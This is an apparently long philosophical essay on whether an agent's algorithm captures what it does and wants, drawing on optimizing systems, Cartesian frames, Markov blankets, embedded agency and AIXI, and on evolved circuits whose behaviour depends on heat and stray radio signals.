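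Flint also objects that the model assumes an unchanging algorithm. For example, a woman puts off her tax return because she assumes she will be just as willing to do it next week, but each delay makes her a little more likely to delay again. Similarly, the standard methods for inferring someone's reward function from behaviour assume that this function stays the same. A machine that used them on a child would make mistakes as the child grew up.

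This objection seems too strong. In Legg and Hutter's theory, an agent is a function of everything it has observed so far, so it can learn while the function stays the same. A child who burns her hand and then avoids the stove may be following one function the whole time. These methods of inference assume a fixed reward function, but the agent model doesn't require one.

The objection does hold for changes that don't arrive as observations. A blow to the head can change how a person acts, and an engineer can change how an agent acts by overwriting L with S. Flint considers the obvious repair of letting some actions and observations modify the policy, but replies that if they can modify every part of it, the basic theorems built on the model no longer apply. He concedes that his robot vacuum cleaner runs the same program each time he turns it on.

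### Systems that end up in the same place

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) offers a physical alternative that needs neither an agent nor an algorithm. It defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

A ball in a valley is a simple optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone nudges it halfway down. A satellite is not an optimizing system with its present orbit as the target, because after a nudge it settles into a different orbit. A capped bottle of water isn't an optimizing system either. The water stays inside, but nothing would bring back a molecule that was outside.

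Flint's example from computing is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly reduces the error $(x^2-2)^2$ by a small step,

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2).$$

From $x = 1$, the first step gives 1.004, and the guess climbs to 1.414. If someone changes $x$ to 5 while the program is running, the next step gives 4.54 and the guess comes back down. Not every starting number will do for this code, although Flint says that any will. From −1 it finds the negative root, and from anything above about 22.4 the guesses grow without limit. This fits his remark that every basin has an edge.

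Suppose the blue-shooting robot is in a closed ring of rooms with an outside power supply, and there are some blue vases where its camera can see them. The target is "no intact blue vases". The robot goes round and shoots the vases. If someone puts a new one in a room it has already cleared, it shoots that one on the next lap. By this definition, the robot and the rooms together are therefore an optimizing system. This is presumably what onlookers notice when they say that the robot exists to destroy blue things.

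However, the basin is quite small. The robot does not shoot a vase behind a cupboard, and if someone puts the colour-inverting lens on the camera, it shoots yellow vases instead of blue ones. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, measured by the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb, so a robot clever enough to remove the lens would score higher.

If the target is instead "nothing registers as blue on the camera", the robot still gets there with the lens on. Alexander thought that revising the robot's goal in this way was overfitting. Flint's definition gives some reason to prefer the revised target, because the system reaches it despite one more kind of disturbance. (The hologram projector defeats both, since the robot fires through the image forever.)

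But the definition also gives a reason to prefer "the rooms are warm", the candidate that holograms never interfered with. The motors heat the rooms until heat escapes as fast as the robot supplies it, and opening a window for a minute delays this only briefly. Flint has a possible answer. He denies that the universe is an optimizing system whose target is disorder, because disordered configurations make up nearly all configurations and so aren't a *small* target. Whether warm rooms are a small target depends on how one counts them. They span only a few degrees, but they include an immense number of arrangements of air molecules.

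*Defining optimization* discusses related difficulties. One can always claim that whatever a system ended up doing was its target, and most definitions count very simple systems as optimizers, though nobody would find them impressive. According to the paper, the first difficulty doesn't seriously threaten such definitions, but a good definition should resolve it.

Another problem for Armstrong's purposes is that he asks what $H$ wants, while Flint's definition applies to the robot and the rooms together. Flint defends this with an example from Daniel Filan. A person working to make money would fail without a liver, which raises the question of whether the liver is optimizing for money. Flint says this question has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He would drop the notion of an optimizer and ask only about whole systems. He also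 sets aside whether optimization requires intentions. A tree qualifies as an optimizing system because it grows back towards full size even after someone cuts it off at the base of the trunk.

Still, Flint accepts that some systems divide fairly well into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. The robot and the vases do, though a tree doesn't. The shooting continues if someone moves the vases, but cutting one wire in the robot may stop it. So $H$ returns, at least approximately, and the algorithm returns too. Flint insists on treating a computer that solves an optimization problem as a physical object whose configurations are arrangements of atoms. But he describes the basin of attraction as the arrangements in which there is a working computer and "it is running the gradient descent algorithm". In principle he could pick out these arrangements by seeing where each one ends up,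 but nobody could do that in practice.

His measure of *retargetability* distinguishes the algorithm from the robot's other physical aspects. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target while leaving it an optimizing system. A ball in a valley generally isn't retargetable. But changing the few bits of the robot's memory that determine which colour the loop checks would make it shoot red vases as reliably as it used to shoot blue ones. No equally small change to its weight or serial number would do that.

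The commenter was right that the algorithm is only one aspect of the robot, but it is the first aspect to examine when predicting what the robot will do to the vases. Flint warns against treating the memory as the "true" engine, since the code does nothing without the rest of the machine. The lens matters too, because it changes the robot's target without changing any part of the loop.

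## The view that the algorithm describes the thing within a chosen boundary

Even if the algorithm is only one aspect of the robot, it can still describe the robot well, provided someone first decides which states and effects the description has to cover. Armstrong seems to have meant something like this when he told the commenter that one can restrict the analysis to the entity itself. There are at least three ways to restrict it, and they lead to different descriptions of what the robot does.

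### Three ways to restrict

One way to choose the boundary is to count only designated outputs as what the entity does. For the blue-shooting robot, these would be wheel movements and laser shots, but not the hum, the shadow or the heat. A simulation that issues the same commands then does the same things as the robot, as theorists want. However, somebody has to decide which outputs to list, and a record of those outputs won't include the fact that the robot has overheated a room.

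Another way to draw the boundary is to include only the entity's internal states. This suits the sealed computer, which goes on ranking outcomes after someone cuts its cables. It also distinguishes the blue-shooting robot from Wei Dai's grid robot, which has the same outputs. But internal states can be a poor guide to what a thing is for. For example, a thermostat might close a switch whenever its sensor reads below 19 °C. If the switch controls a boiler, the thermostat holds the room at about 19 °C. If it controls an air conditioner, the thermostat makes a cold room colder. The circuit follows the same rule in both cases, so someone who looked only at the circuit couldn't tell which device it controlled. Looking only at internal states doesn't exclude irrelevant physical details either, since the temperature of the robot's motors and the rust on its axles are also internal states.

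The remaining option is to expand the list of outputs to include every effect the entity has. This is hardly a restriction, but it answers the commenter completely because it leaves no effect out. It also makes the algorithm much less useful. The two robots with old and new motors run the same loop but would now have different outputs, so nobody could work out what a robot does from its loop. A simulation of the robot would no longer count as doing what the robot does, because it doesn't warm any corridors.

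Armstrong's phrase "the entity itself" perhaps fits the internal states best. But his definitions of doing and wanting depend on the short list of outputs, so it matters whether anyone can write such a list without losing something.

### When the outputs are enough

Let $s$ be the entity's internal state, $\text{out}(s)$ its designated output, $e$ the present state of the environment and $e'$ the next one. The short list loses nothing about the entity's influence on the environment if, for every $e$ and $s$ that can occur,

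$$P(e' \mid e, s) = P(e' \mid e, \text{out}(s)).$$

That is, someone who knows the present state of the environment and the output can't improve their prediction of the environment by learning more about the entity.

Suppose the thermostat's internal state consists of whether its switch is on or off and whether its processor is idle or busy. The switch, which controls a boiler, is the only designated output, although a busy processor also gives off a little heat. The environment's state is the air temperature at the sensor, in whole degrees, and each step lasts ten minutes.

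First put the sensor on a long cable, far from the processor. When the air there is at 19 °C and the boiler is off, it cools to 18 °C in the next ten minutes with probability 0.8, and otherwise stays at 19 °C. The processor makes no difference:

$$P(18 \mid 19, \text{off}, \text{idle}) = P(18 \mid 19, \text{off}, \text{busy}) = 0.8.$$

If the same is true at other temperatures and with the boiler on, the condition holds, and the position of the switch is all anyone needs to know about the thermostat.

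Now put the sensor in the same plastic case as the processor. A busy processor keeps the air around the sensor warm, so the two probabilities come apart:

$$P(18 \mid 19, \text{off}, \text{idle}) = 0.8, \qquad P(18 \mid 19, \text{off}, \text{busy}) = 0.3.$$

The output is "off" both times, but the temperature at the sensor depends on something else inside the thermostat, so the condition fails. Someone who knew only that the switch was off and that the processor is busy half the time would put the chance of cooling at 0.55, which is wrong in both cases. The error grows over repeated steps. If the processor stays busy for an hour, the chance that the sensor reads 19 °C throughout is $0.7^6$, or about 12%. When that happens, the boiler stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. Using 0.55 at every step would give a chance below 1%.

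When the condition holds, the thermostat's policy completely describes how it influences the environment. Suppose a person or another device replaced the thermostat and worked the switch in the same way in response to the same temperatures. Every possible sequence of temperatures would be as likely as before, because each temperature depends only on the previous one and the switch.

Whether the condition holds depends on what $e$ includes. Even with the sensor on its cable, a busy processor slightly warms the wall behind it. In the example, $e$ is only the air temperature at the sensor, so the wall doesn't count. If $e$ also included the wall's temperature to a hundredth of a degree, the condition would fail. The commenter, who counts every effect, would presumably include the wall, while someone who only wants to know whether the boiler will come on would leave it out.

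Letting $\text{out}(s)$ be the whole of $s$ also satisfies the condition, but trivially, because both sides of the equation are then the same expression. This choice corresponds to the list that covers every effect.

### Moving the line

An engineer could restore the condition for the thermostat in the plastic case by counting the processor's heat as one of its outputs. She could also move the boundary so that the air inside the case belongs to the thermostat and the environment begins outside the case. If the case leaks very little heat, the room cools at the same rate whether the processor is busy or idle, and the condition holds with the switch as the only output.

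The new boundary changes the algorithm, however, even though no part of the device has changed. The input is now the temperature of the room instead of the temperature at the sensor, so the rule is no longer simply to call for heat below 19 °C. Suppose the processor adds two degrees inside the case when it is busy. The thermostat then calls for heat when the room is below 19 °C if the processor is idle, and below 17 °C if it is busy. So the choice of boundary helps determine which algorithm describes the thing, as it did when somebody put the colour-inverting lens on the robot's camera.

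Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a talk that introduced a theory of the same name, treats this choice as something the mathematics should make explicit. A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world $a \cdot e$ to each pair. If the sets are finite, this is just a table. In Garrabrant's example, a person decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

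| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | none in rain | none in sun |

The same four worlds can be arranged in other tables. Swapping the rows and columns makes the weather the agent and the person part of its environment. A table could also be drawn from the point of view of a bystander who decides nothing, or with the person and the weather as a single agent that decides everything.

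| Agent | Rows | Columns | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 2 | whether there is an umbrella |
| Weather | 2 | 2 | whether it rains |
| Bystander | 1 | 4 | nothing |
| Person and weather together | 4 | 1 | which of the four worlds comes about |

All four tables are correct. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accordingly describes a frame as a way of conceptually carving up the world rather than a basic feature of it.

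Control has an exact definition here. An agent can *ensure* a set of worlds $S$ if at least one row lies entirely inside $S$, and can *prevent* $S$ if at least one row lies entirely outside it. It *controls* $S$ if it can do both:

$$\exists a\,\forall e:\ a\cdot e \in S \quad\text{and}\quad \exists a'\,\forall e:\ a'\cdot e \notin S.$$

If the person sees the weather before deciding, the table has two more rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it's sunny". The person then also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather. If someone adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the person is born, the person controls nothing, because every row now includes that outcome.

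These definitions don't need a list of output channels. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of someone who wonders whether her output is the way she moves her mouth or the words she says. With a frame, she can instead ask what she can make happen, and the answer may include both. Likewise, if the robot can ensure that a room is warm and can also ensure that it isn't, it controls the warmth, whether or not anybody thinks of heat as an output.

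That assumes the worlds in the table differ in warmth, but they don't have to. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a later paper on the theory, explains how to move between finer and coarser sets of worlds. A fine set might distinguish Amy eating a sandwich in red socks from Amy eating it in yellow socks, while a coarse set has only one world with a sandwich. The paper treats rows with identical entries as the same act, since the agent has nothing to choose between. For the thermostat with the sensor on a cable, "off and idle" and "off and busy" are duplicates as long as the worlds record only the temperature at the sensor. With the sensor in the case, the rows differ and can't be merged. So the condition for merging rows is roughly the condition for a lossless restriction, without the probabilities.

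The theory doesn't determine which table to use, and Armstrong would need more even if it did. A frame describes what an agent could do but does not yet specify what it actually does or wants. If each row is a whole policy, a thermostat with a fixed program only ever occupies one row, and someone has to read the program or watch the thermostat to find out which.

### Blankets

Some theorists think they can find the boundary in a system's statistics instead of choosing it. They use the Markov blanket, a concept that Judea Pearl introduced for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables whose values, once known, leave nothing more to learn about it from the rest of the network.

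The blanket consists of the variable's parents, its children and the other parents of its children. Suppose the thermostat's switch depends on the sensor reading, and whether the boiler fires depends on the switch and the gas supply. The blanket of the switch is then the sensor reading, the boiler and the gas supply. The gas supply belongs in it because, if the boiler isn't firing, learning that the gas is cut off makes it less likely that the switch is off.

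The condition for a lossless restriction is a claim of the same type, namely that the rest of the thermostat's state is irrelevant to what the environment does next, given $e$ and the output.

Karl Friston and others use blankets more ambitiously. According to Friston's free energy principle, self-organising systems keep up their exchanges with their surroundings by minimising a quantity called free energy, and a Markov blanket separates each system from those surroundings. In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that push each other about in a viscous fluid and also affect each other electrochemically. At the end of the run he tabulated which particles affected which electrochemically, labelled the eight most densely connected ones "internal", and traced their parents, children and co-parents. The particles in the blanket formed a ring around the internal ones, rather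 like a cell membrane.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this literature confuses a model with the system it describes. A blanket in Pearl's sense is a property of a diagram that a scientist uses as a model, so treating it as a physical boundary in the system mistakes something abstract for something concrete. They don't deny that someone could defend the physical claim, but the defence would need further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics doesn't supply.

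The details of the soup simulation support this. All the forces act only at short range, so Bruineberg and colleagues aren't surprised that the particles connected to the internal ones surround them. Friston also left the Newtonian forces out of his table without giving a reason, although they were in the simulation. This is much the same objection as the one about Armstrong's robot, since the model leaves out the effect a particle has when it pushes its neighbour.

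Their best point is that tracing a blanket gives a boundary only after somebody has decided what is inside. In an example network with 18 hidden variables, they label one variable "internal" and trace its blanket, then do the same for another and get a different blanket. An interpreter who has already picked $H$ can use this procedure to find which variables stand between $H$ and the rest of the model, but not to determine what $H$ is.

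Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a blanket that is only a tool. But they think a sharp division between blankets that are tools and blankets that are real boundaries neglects the positions in between. That seems fair, since a model of a cell that puts its boundary at the membrane is a better guide to the cell than one that puts it through the nucleus, even if both have blankets. By contrast, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) suggests that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder", because an agent has to represent its own boundary to work out which events are consequences of its actions.

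### A man and his stick

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point from boundaries to agency itself. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking for any of these four properties requires an arbitrary prior commitment. They call the four commitments together a reference frame, and conclude that whether something is an agent depends on the reference frame.

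The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of how the boundary can vary. A man's stick can count as part of what he acts and observes with, or as part of his surroundings, depending on what he is doing with it. Nan Jiang gives the example of a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. One can draw the boundary around the whole network and the random number generator, or only around the last few layers. The choice can change important quantities, including the best policy.

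The other commitments work similarly. Whether a thing is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could count as having that as its goal, unless some principle excludes such goals. A device that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule linking inputs to outputs has to change.

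The argument about the stick is weaker than it looks, because the man and the man-with-stick could be two systems, each with a definite policy. Similarly, a car weighs more with its trailer than without it, but that doesn't make weight depend on a frame of reference. The car and the car-with-trailer are two objects, each with a definite weight. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case rests on all four conditions, not just on the boundary. They also say that their argument is philosophical and that a formal definition and proof are still to come.

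"Arbitrary" may also be too strong, because in Bohr's example the right boundary depends on the activity, which gives a reason for choosing it. A man uses a stick much as he uses his fingers when he feels his way along a dark corridor with it, but not when he carries it home under his arm.

### An agent made of cells

A Cartesian frame formally separates the agent from its environment, but a real agent is part of the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a complete model of that environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which wouldn't fit inside the agent's head.

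*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) begins with a world and builds the agent inside it. This world can carry out any computation, and every location follows the same local rule. The paper's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells. An agent is a set of internal cells $\Theta$, with input cells $X$ and output cells $Y$. At each step it reads its input $x$, produces the output $y = \pi(x, \theta)$ and moves to the internal state $\theta' = u(x, \theta)$.

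A further difficulty with looking only at internal states is that the internal cells' next state also depends on the cells around them. In the Game of Life, predicting one cell a single tick ahead requires the states of that cell and its 8 neighbours. The number of surrounding cells needed rises to 24 for two ticks ahead and 440 for ten.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the usual picture of agent and environment comes back under one condition. For some number of steps $k$, the cells outside $\Theta$ that determine what happens in $\Theta$ must be exactly the input cells,

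$$b^k(\Theta) = X.$$

The agent is then equivalent to a policy with a memory, acting on an environment that it can only partly observe. The condition on inputs requires that the environment affect the agent only through its sensor readings. A thermostat would violate it if damp got into the circuit and changed how it switches. A lossless description must also meet the condition on outputs. This may fail in the Game of Life, where every cell affects its neighbours, so internal cells may have effects that don't go through $Y$.

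In this theory, the agent is a physical part of its world and still has an algorithm, but its size limits what that algorithm can be. With 100 internal cells that are each on or off, an agent has at most $2^{100}$ internal states, so it can't produce some sequences of inputs and outputs, and no region of this kind could contain AIXI.

This view doesn't specify where to draw the boundary. Every finite block of cells has surroundings that help determine its next state, even a block that stays empty forever, so having a boundary isn't a sign of being an agent. The cells inside the boundary also stay in place, while a glider soon moves out of any block drawn around it, so an observer has to keep redrawing the boundary to follow the glider. The observer must also choose which patterns of cells stand for which symbols.

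The location of the boundary affects what one can measure. Lewandowski and colleagues define an agent's *interactivity* as the complexity of its future inputs and outputs, minus the complexity that remains once the past is known. Complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. An agent scores low if it repeats itself, because its future is simple, or if it behaves randomly, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. The score depends only on the inputs and outputs recorded at the boundary, so moving the boundary can change the score of the same machine.

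### Drawing a line for a purpose

Anyone who asks what a thing wants has already chosen a boundary, because they must be able to say which part of the world they are asking about. It would be odd for them to then object that the answer depends on that choice, or to conclude that there are no agents because every boundary between agent and environment exists only in someone's description of the world.

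A person can also choose a boundary without choosing what they find within it. A programmer checking the thermostat's software draws the boundary around the processor and finds that it correctly calls for heat below 19 °C. A heating engineer investigating why the tenants are cold draws it around the plastic case and finds that the thermostat sometimes doesn't call for heat until 17 °C. Both findings are correct for the boundaries chosen.

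Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, but they mention one possible criterion, which they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, of preferring the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. For the robot with the colour-inverting lens, the predicted shots are the same whether or not the lens counts as part of the robot, as long as it stays on. If somebody takes the lens off, only the description that left it outside the robot still works. That is a good reason to count the lens as part of the environment, at least for someone who expects it to come off.

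## Whether effects outside the output channels can be set aside

Neither Armstrong nor the commenter asked whether the robot's other effects could be left out of a description without making it wrong. The answer depends on the effect. The robot's weight doesn't vary with what it computes, but its heat does, and some of that heat may disturb the robot itself. Suppose the robot stores its blue threshold as the binary number 10000000, which is 128, in a memory chip beside the processor. If the heat changes the leading 1 to a 0, the threshold becomes 0, almost everything counts as blue, and the robot fires at whatever is in front of it.

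The commenter's complaint about effects unrelated to any algorithm applies to weight, which Armstrong can safely ignore, but not to heat, which is a much bigger problem for him.

### A rotten floor

The robot's weight can affect what happens to it. If one corridor has a rotten floor that bears only 30 kilograms, the 40-kilogram robot will fall through. But anyone can predict the fall from the robot's outputs if their description of the corridor includes the fact that the floor gives way under this robot. Every program that drives the robot down that corridor has the same result. As with the thermostat whose sensor was on a long cable, the list of outputs omits nothing needed for the prediction. The robot weighs the same in every internal state, so learning more about its internal state doesn't improve the prediction.

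Weight does make a difference between machines, since a 20-kilogram robot running the same loop would cross safely. An analyst can account for this by treating the two loops as acting on different environments, one where "forward" leads to a fall and one where it doesn't. This sounds artificial when there is only one floor, but the analyst already has to treat wheels this way, because the same command moves a robot with bigger wheels further.

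The analyst can measure the weight once and then ignore it, but no single number describes the heat, because the heat depends on the steps the program takes to produce its output.

### Ten prizes and a thermometer

Soares invented the Heating Up game to show that heat can matter. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, worth 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, worth 10 in total. To crack the box, the agent must reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute but takes enormous work to run backwards. The box also has a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes, and the agent gets 0 whatever it does.

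Soares gives no temperatures, so these numbers are only illustrative. The room is at 20 °C, and the box destroys its prizes if the agent reaches 60 °C. Reversing the hash takes 50 minutes of computing. Each minute of computing warms the agent by 2 degrees, and each minute of rest cools it by 1 degree until it returns to room temperature. The agent observes nothing new until it acts.

A program called Sprint computes without a break and reaches 60 °C after 20 minutes, which destroys the prizes. It finishes the calculation at minute 50, waits until minute 130, and cracks an empty box. Another program, Stagger, computes for 10 minutes at a time and rests for 20 minutes in between, so it never gets hotter than 40 °C. It finishes its fifth burst at minute 130 and cracks a full box. Both programs output nothing for 130 minutes and then issue the same command. They therefore have the same policy,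 even if the policy includes timing, but Sprint scores 0 and Stagger scores 10.

Now the same programs run on a more efficient machine, which warms by only half a degree per minute of computing. The table also includes Grab, a program that takes one prize immediately.

| Program | Score on the first machine | Score on the efficient machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 (reaches 60 °C) | 10 (peaks at 45 °C) |
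| Stagger | 10 (peaks at 40 °C) | 10 (peaks at 25 °C) |
| Grab | 1 | 1 |

Sprint's score depends on the machine, so the algorithm alone doesn't determine it either. Soares likewise says that whether a clever agent can work out how to crack the box without overheating depends on its specific hardware.

It is easy to see why the Legg–Hutter score can't express this game. In that theory, an environment $M$ receives the agent's actions and nothing else. Sprint and Stagger respond to the same observations with the same actions, so

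$$R_M(\text{Sprint}) = R_M(\text{Stagger}) \quad \text{for every } M.$$

The game requires an environment that gives one of them nothing and the other all ten prizes. The theory caps total reward at 1, but dividing every prize by ten doesn't help. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of set-up with Alexei, who plays a video game and can affect it only through the controller. He may think about his next move for a second or an hour, and may be sweating by the end, but the game receives only his button presses.

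A reader of Soares's work suggested giving the computer sensors that measure its own heat and adding their readings to its observations. The agent could then learn which actions go with overheating. This would help a real computer, but it doesn't fix the score. In the theory, the environment has to produce all the observations, including the sensor readings, from the actions alone, so it would have to give Sprint and Stagger the same readings.

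The difference between these programs also affects what an interpreter says they want. Judging by their outputs, both seem to be after ten prizes. An interpreter who reads Stagger's code but ignores heat will see the rests as a waste of 80 minutes, when they are evidence that Stagger, or its programmer, is trying to keep the prizes intact. Leaving out heat therefore leads an interpreter to misread Stagger's purpose, even though heat is not something Stagger wants. Armstrong's definition of what $H$ *is* distinguishes the two programs, since their algorithms differ, but his definition of what $H$ *does* can distinguish them only if heat counts as an output.

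### A robot that reads programs

In the Heating Up game, the box responds to how much the agent computes. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of AIXI proposed another game, in which the agent's surroundings respond to the text of its program. This game takes place in Botworld, a toy world of cells where robots can inspect one another's code.

The game has two cells, two robots and three time steps. The player's robot starts in the left cell, which is the player's home, and carries nothing. The robot in the right cell holds something very valuable, which the player wants in the left cell at the end. That robot normally stays in place. But if another robot has been in its cell for two turns, it inspects the visitor's code and moves left if the code is exactly the smallest program that never does anything.

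To win, the player's robot must move right and then turn itself into the smallest do-nothing program. A robot that moved right and then did nothing on every turn while keeping a large program would have the same outputs as one that turned itself into the smallest do-nothing program, but it wouldn't get the prize.

The participant claimed that AIXI would lose. It would discover that the best program moves right and rewrites itself, and would then copy that program's outputs. But after moving right and doing nothing, it would still contain AIXI's code, and the other robot would see this.

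Other participants thought this misdescribed AIXI. One said that AIXI would sit in the right cell only until this failed to move the other robot, and would then drop every hypothesis that sitting there was enough. Another said that AIXI is a reinforcement learner, a system that improves by trial and reward, so nobody should expect it to do well in a single game of fixed length. AIXI also searches through programs to predict its environment, and chooses between actions. The system in the example searches for a good program to imitate and learns nothing, so it isn't AIXI. The participant who had proposed the game replied that the example assumed an AIXI that had already trained on the game.

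The critics seem right about the sketch, but a robot that has no output for changing its code can't win the prize by learning. It can only learn that none of its outputs work. If rewriting its code is one of its outputs, as one critic assumed, the robot does get rewritten and can win. In either case, the two robots that sit still show that outputs don't determine which robot gets the prize, and neither of them has to be AIXI.

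The promised longer treatment was a LessWrong post, *Failures of an embodied AIXI*. It uses AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, and a game where a robot must change its own code to commit itself to a trade. The post considers connecting AIXItl's output to its source code, but says that the result would no longer be AIXItl. One commenter replied that it would be AIXItl for at least one step, but expected it to perform very badly after that because it would have too little information about self-modification to choose a useful successor.

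Another commenter proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine. The computer would treat each output of AIXItl as a new program, save a backup of itself, run the new program, and then reload the backup. To make this safe, every new program would have to halt, have no access to the backup, and end with an instruction to reload it. A machine running AIXItl could then rewrite its own code, which is a good answer to the claim that it can't. But this setup wouldn't win the prize in the two-cell game, because a program that ends by reloading a backup is longer than the smallest program that does nothing.

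### A laser cutter in the simulation

A participant in the discussion under *Failures of an embodied AIXI* said that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its calculations, but would still expect those calculations to come out the same if the contents changed. It therefore wouldn't give up any reward to stop a cosmic ray or heat from its own processor from flipping a bit.

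One objection is that AIXI could learn about effects outside its output channels. Its hypotheses include detailed physical simulations of a room containing a motherboard, a camera and a mirror. As evidence comes in, AIXI should give more and more weight to simulations that include a machine very like itself.

The objector found a gap while working through an example. AIXI evaluates an action by feeding it into each simulation, where it sets the voltage on the simulated motherboard's output wire. Suppose a laser cutter in the simulation slices the motherboard in half. Nothing can now travel from the input wire to the output wire, but the simulation still sets the output voltage as if the motherboard were intact, so it gets this wire wrong even if its physics is accurate everywhere else. The objector conceded the point, but later reread an introduction to AIXI and was no longer certain that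 the theory works this way.

That uncertainty was reasonable. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth (2025) reports that he couldn't find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails when it is part of its environment. He and Marcus Hutter then investigated the claim and got some surprising positive results as well as negative ones.

Armstrong thinks it matters more whether the machine is still following the algorithm that someone has attributed to it. When heat flips the digit in the robot's memory, the environment affects the robot without going through its sensors, and the loop no longer describes what the robot does. An interpreter who assumed that the loop was still running might conclude that the robot had come to hate everything. Engineers work hard to make such accidents rare, so the assumption is usually safe for computers, but it is less safe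 for a system that nobody designed.

### A chip that used more than its wires

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit produced by artificial evolution on a real chip. The chip is a grid of cells, and the bits in its memory determine which logic function each cell computes and which neighbours it receives signals from. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. It had no clock or other timing component. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

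A computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random changes to each string. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect in an oscilloscope photograph, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

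Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random and held them at constant values, releasing a cell if holding it constant made the circuit perform worse. This left 32 needed cells, some of which had no wired path to the output. No neighbour used the result of the function in one of these cells, although other signals passed through the cell. Holding that result constant still severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that such cells affect their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

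The diagram of gates and wires, from which an engineer would normally read the circuit's algorithm, omits influences that this circuit depends on. One is a cell's effect on its neighbours through the power supply, which helps the chip tell the tones apart. In an ordinary chip this effect is a by-product, and a harmful one if it is large enough to notice. Thompson concludes that the gates aren't doing logic at all, and that the circuit is a system of continuously varying voltages. It may have an exact description, but the logical functions that the 1,800 bits select don't provide one.

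The bits don't determine the circuit's behaviour either. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. The circuit's behaviour also depends on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved, with the chip's case at around 31 °C. When Thompson warmed the case to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the faster tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the case fell to 23.5 °C, the output for the slower tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

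This problem differs from the one in the Heating Up game. The circuit has one input wire and one output wire, and within its temperature range, the signals on them describe its behavior extremely well. Other effects can therefore be left out of the *policy* without harm, but omitting them from the *algorithm* gives an account of the circuit that doesn't work.

Thompson explains why this rarely happens with circuits that people design. To understand what they are building, designers break a system into parts, restrict how the parts can interact, and do the same at the next level up. This allows them to ignore everything except the signals on the wires. Armstrong's $H$ is often a human being, and the brain evolved without needing to be understandable. It might therefore depend on stray influences as this chip does, which is a reason to check before reading a person's algorithm off a diagram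 of neurons and connections.

### A radio that nobody designed

A by-product of one machine can also be an input to another. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The experiment used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was to oscillate at 25 kHz without a capacitor, which conventional oscillators use for timing. Because oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, the scoring also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

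Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating, by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough for the circuits to score well over the two milliseconds that each test lasted. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Bird and Layzell also found that in many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone put a hand nearby. It stayed high while the person remained there, but fell if the person was earthed.

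The computers' radio emissions are a clear example of an effect outside the output channels. The people using the computers could ignore these emissions as long as nothing they cared about responded to them. That changed when somebody put an evolving circuit in the same room, because the circuit did respond. Examining only the machine that produces a by-product therefore isn't enough to tell whether the by-product matters.

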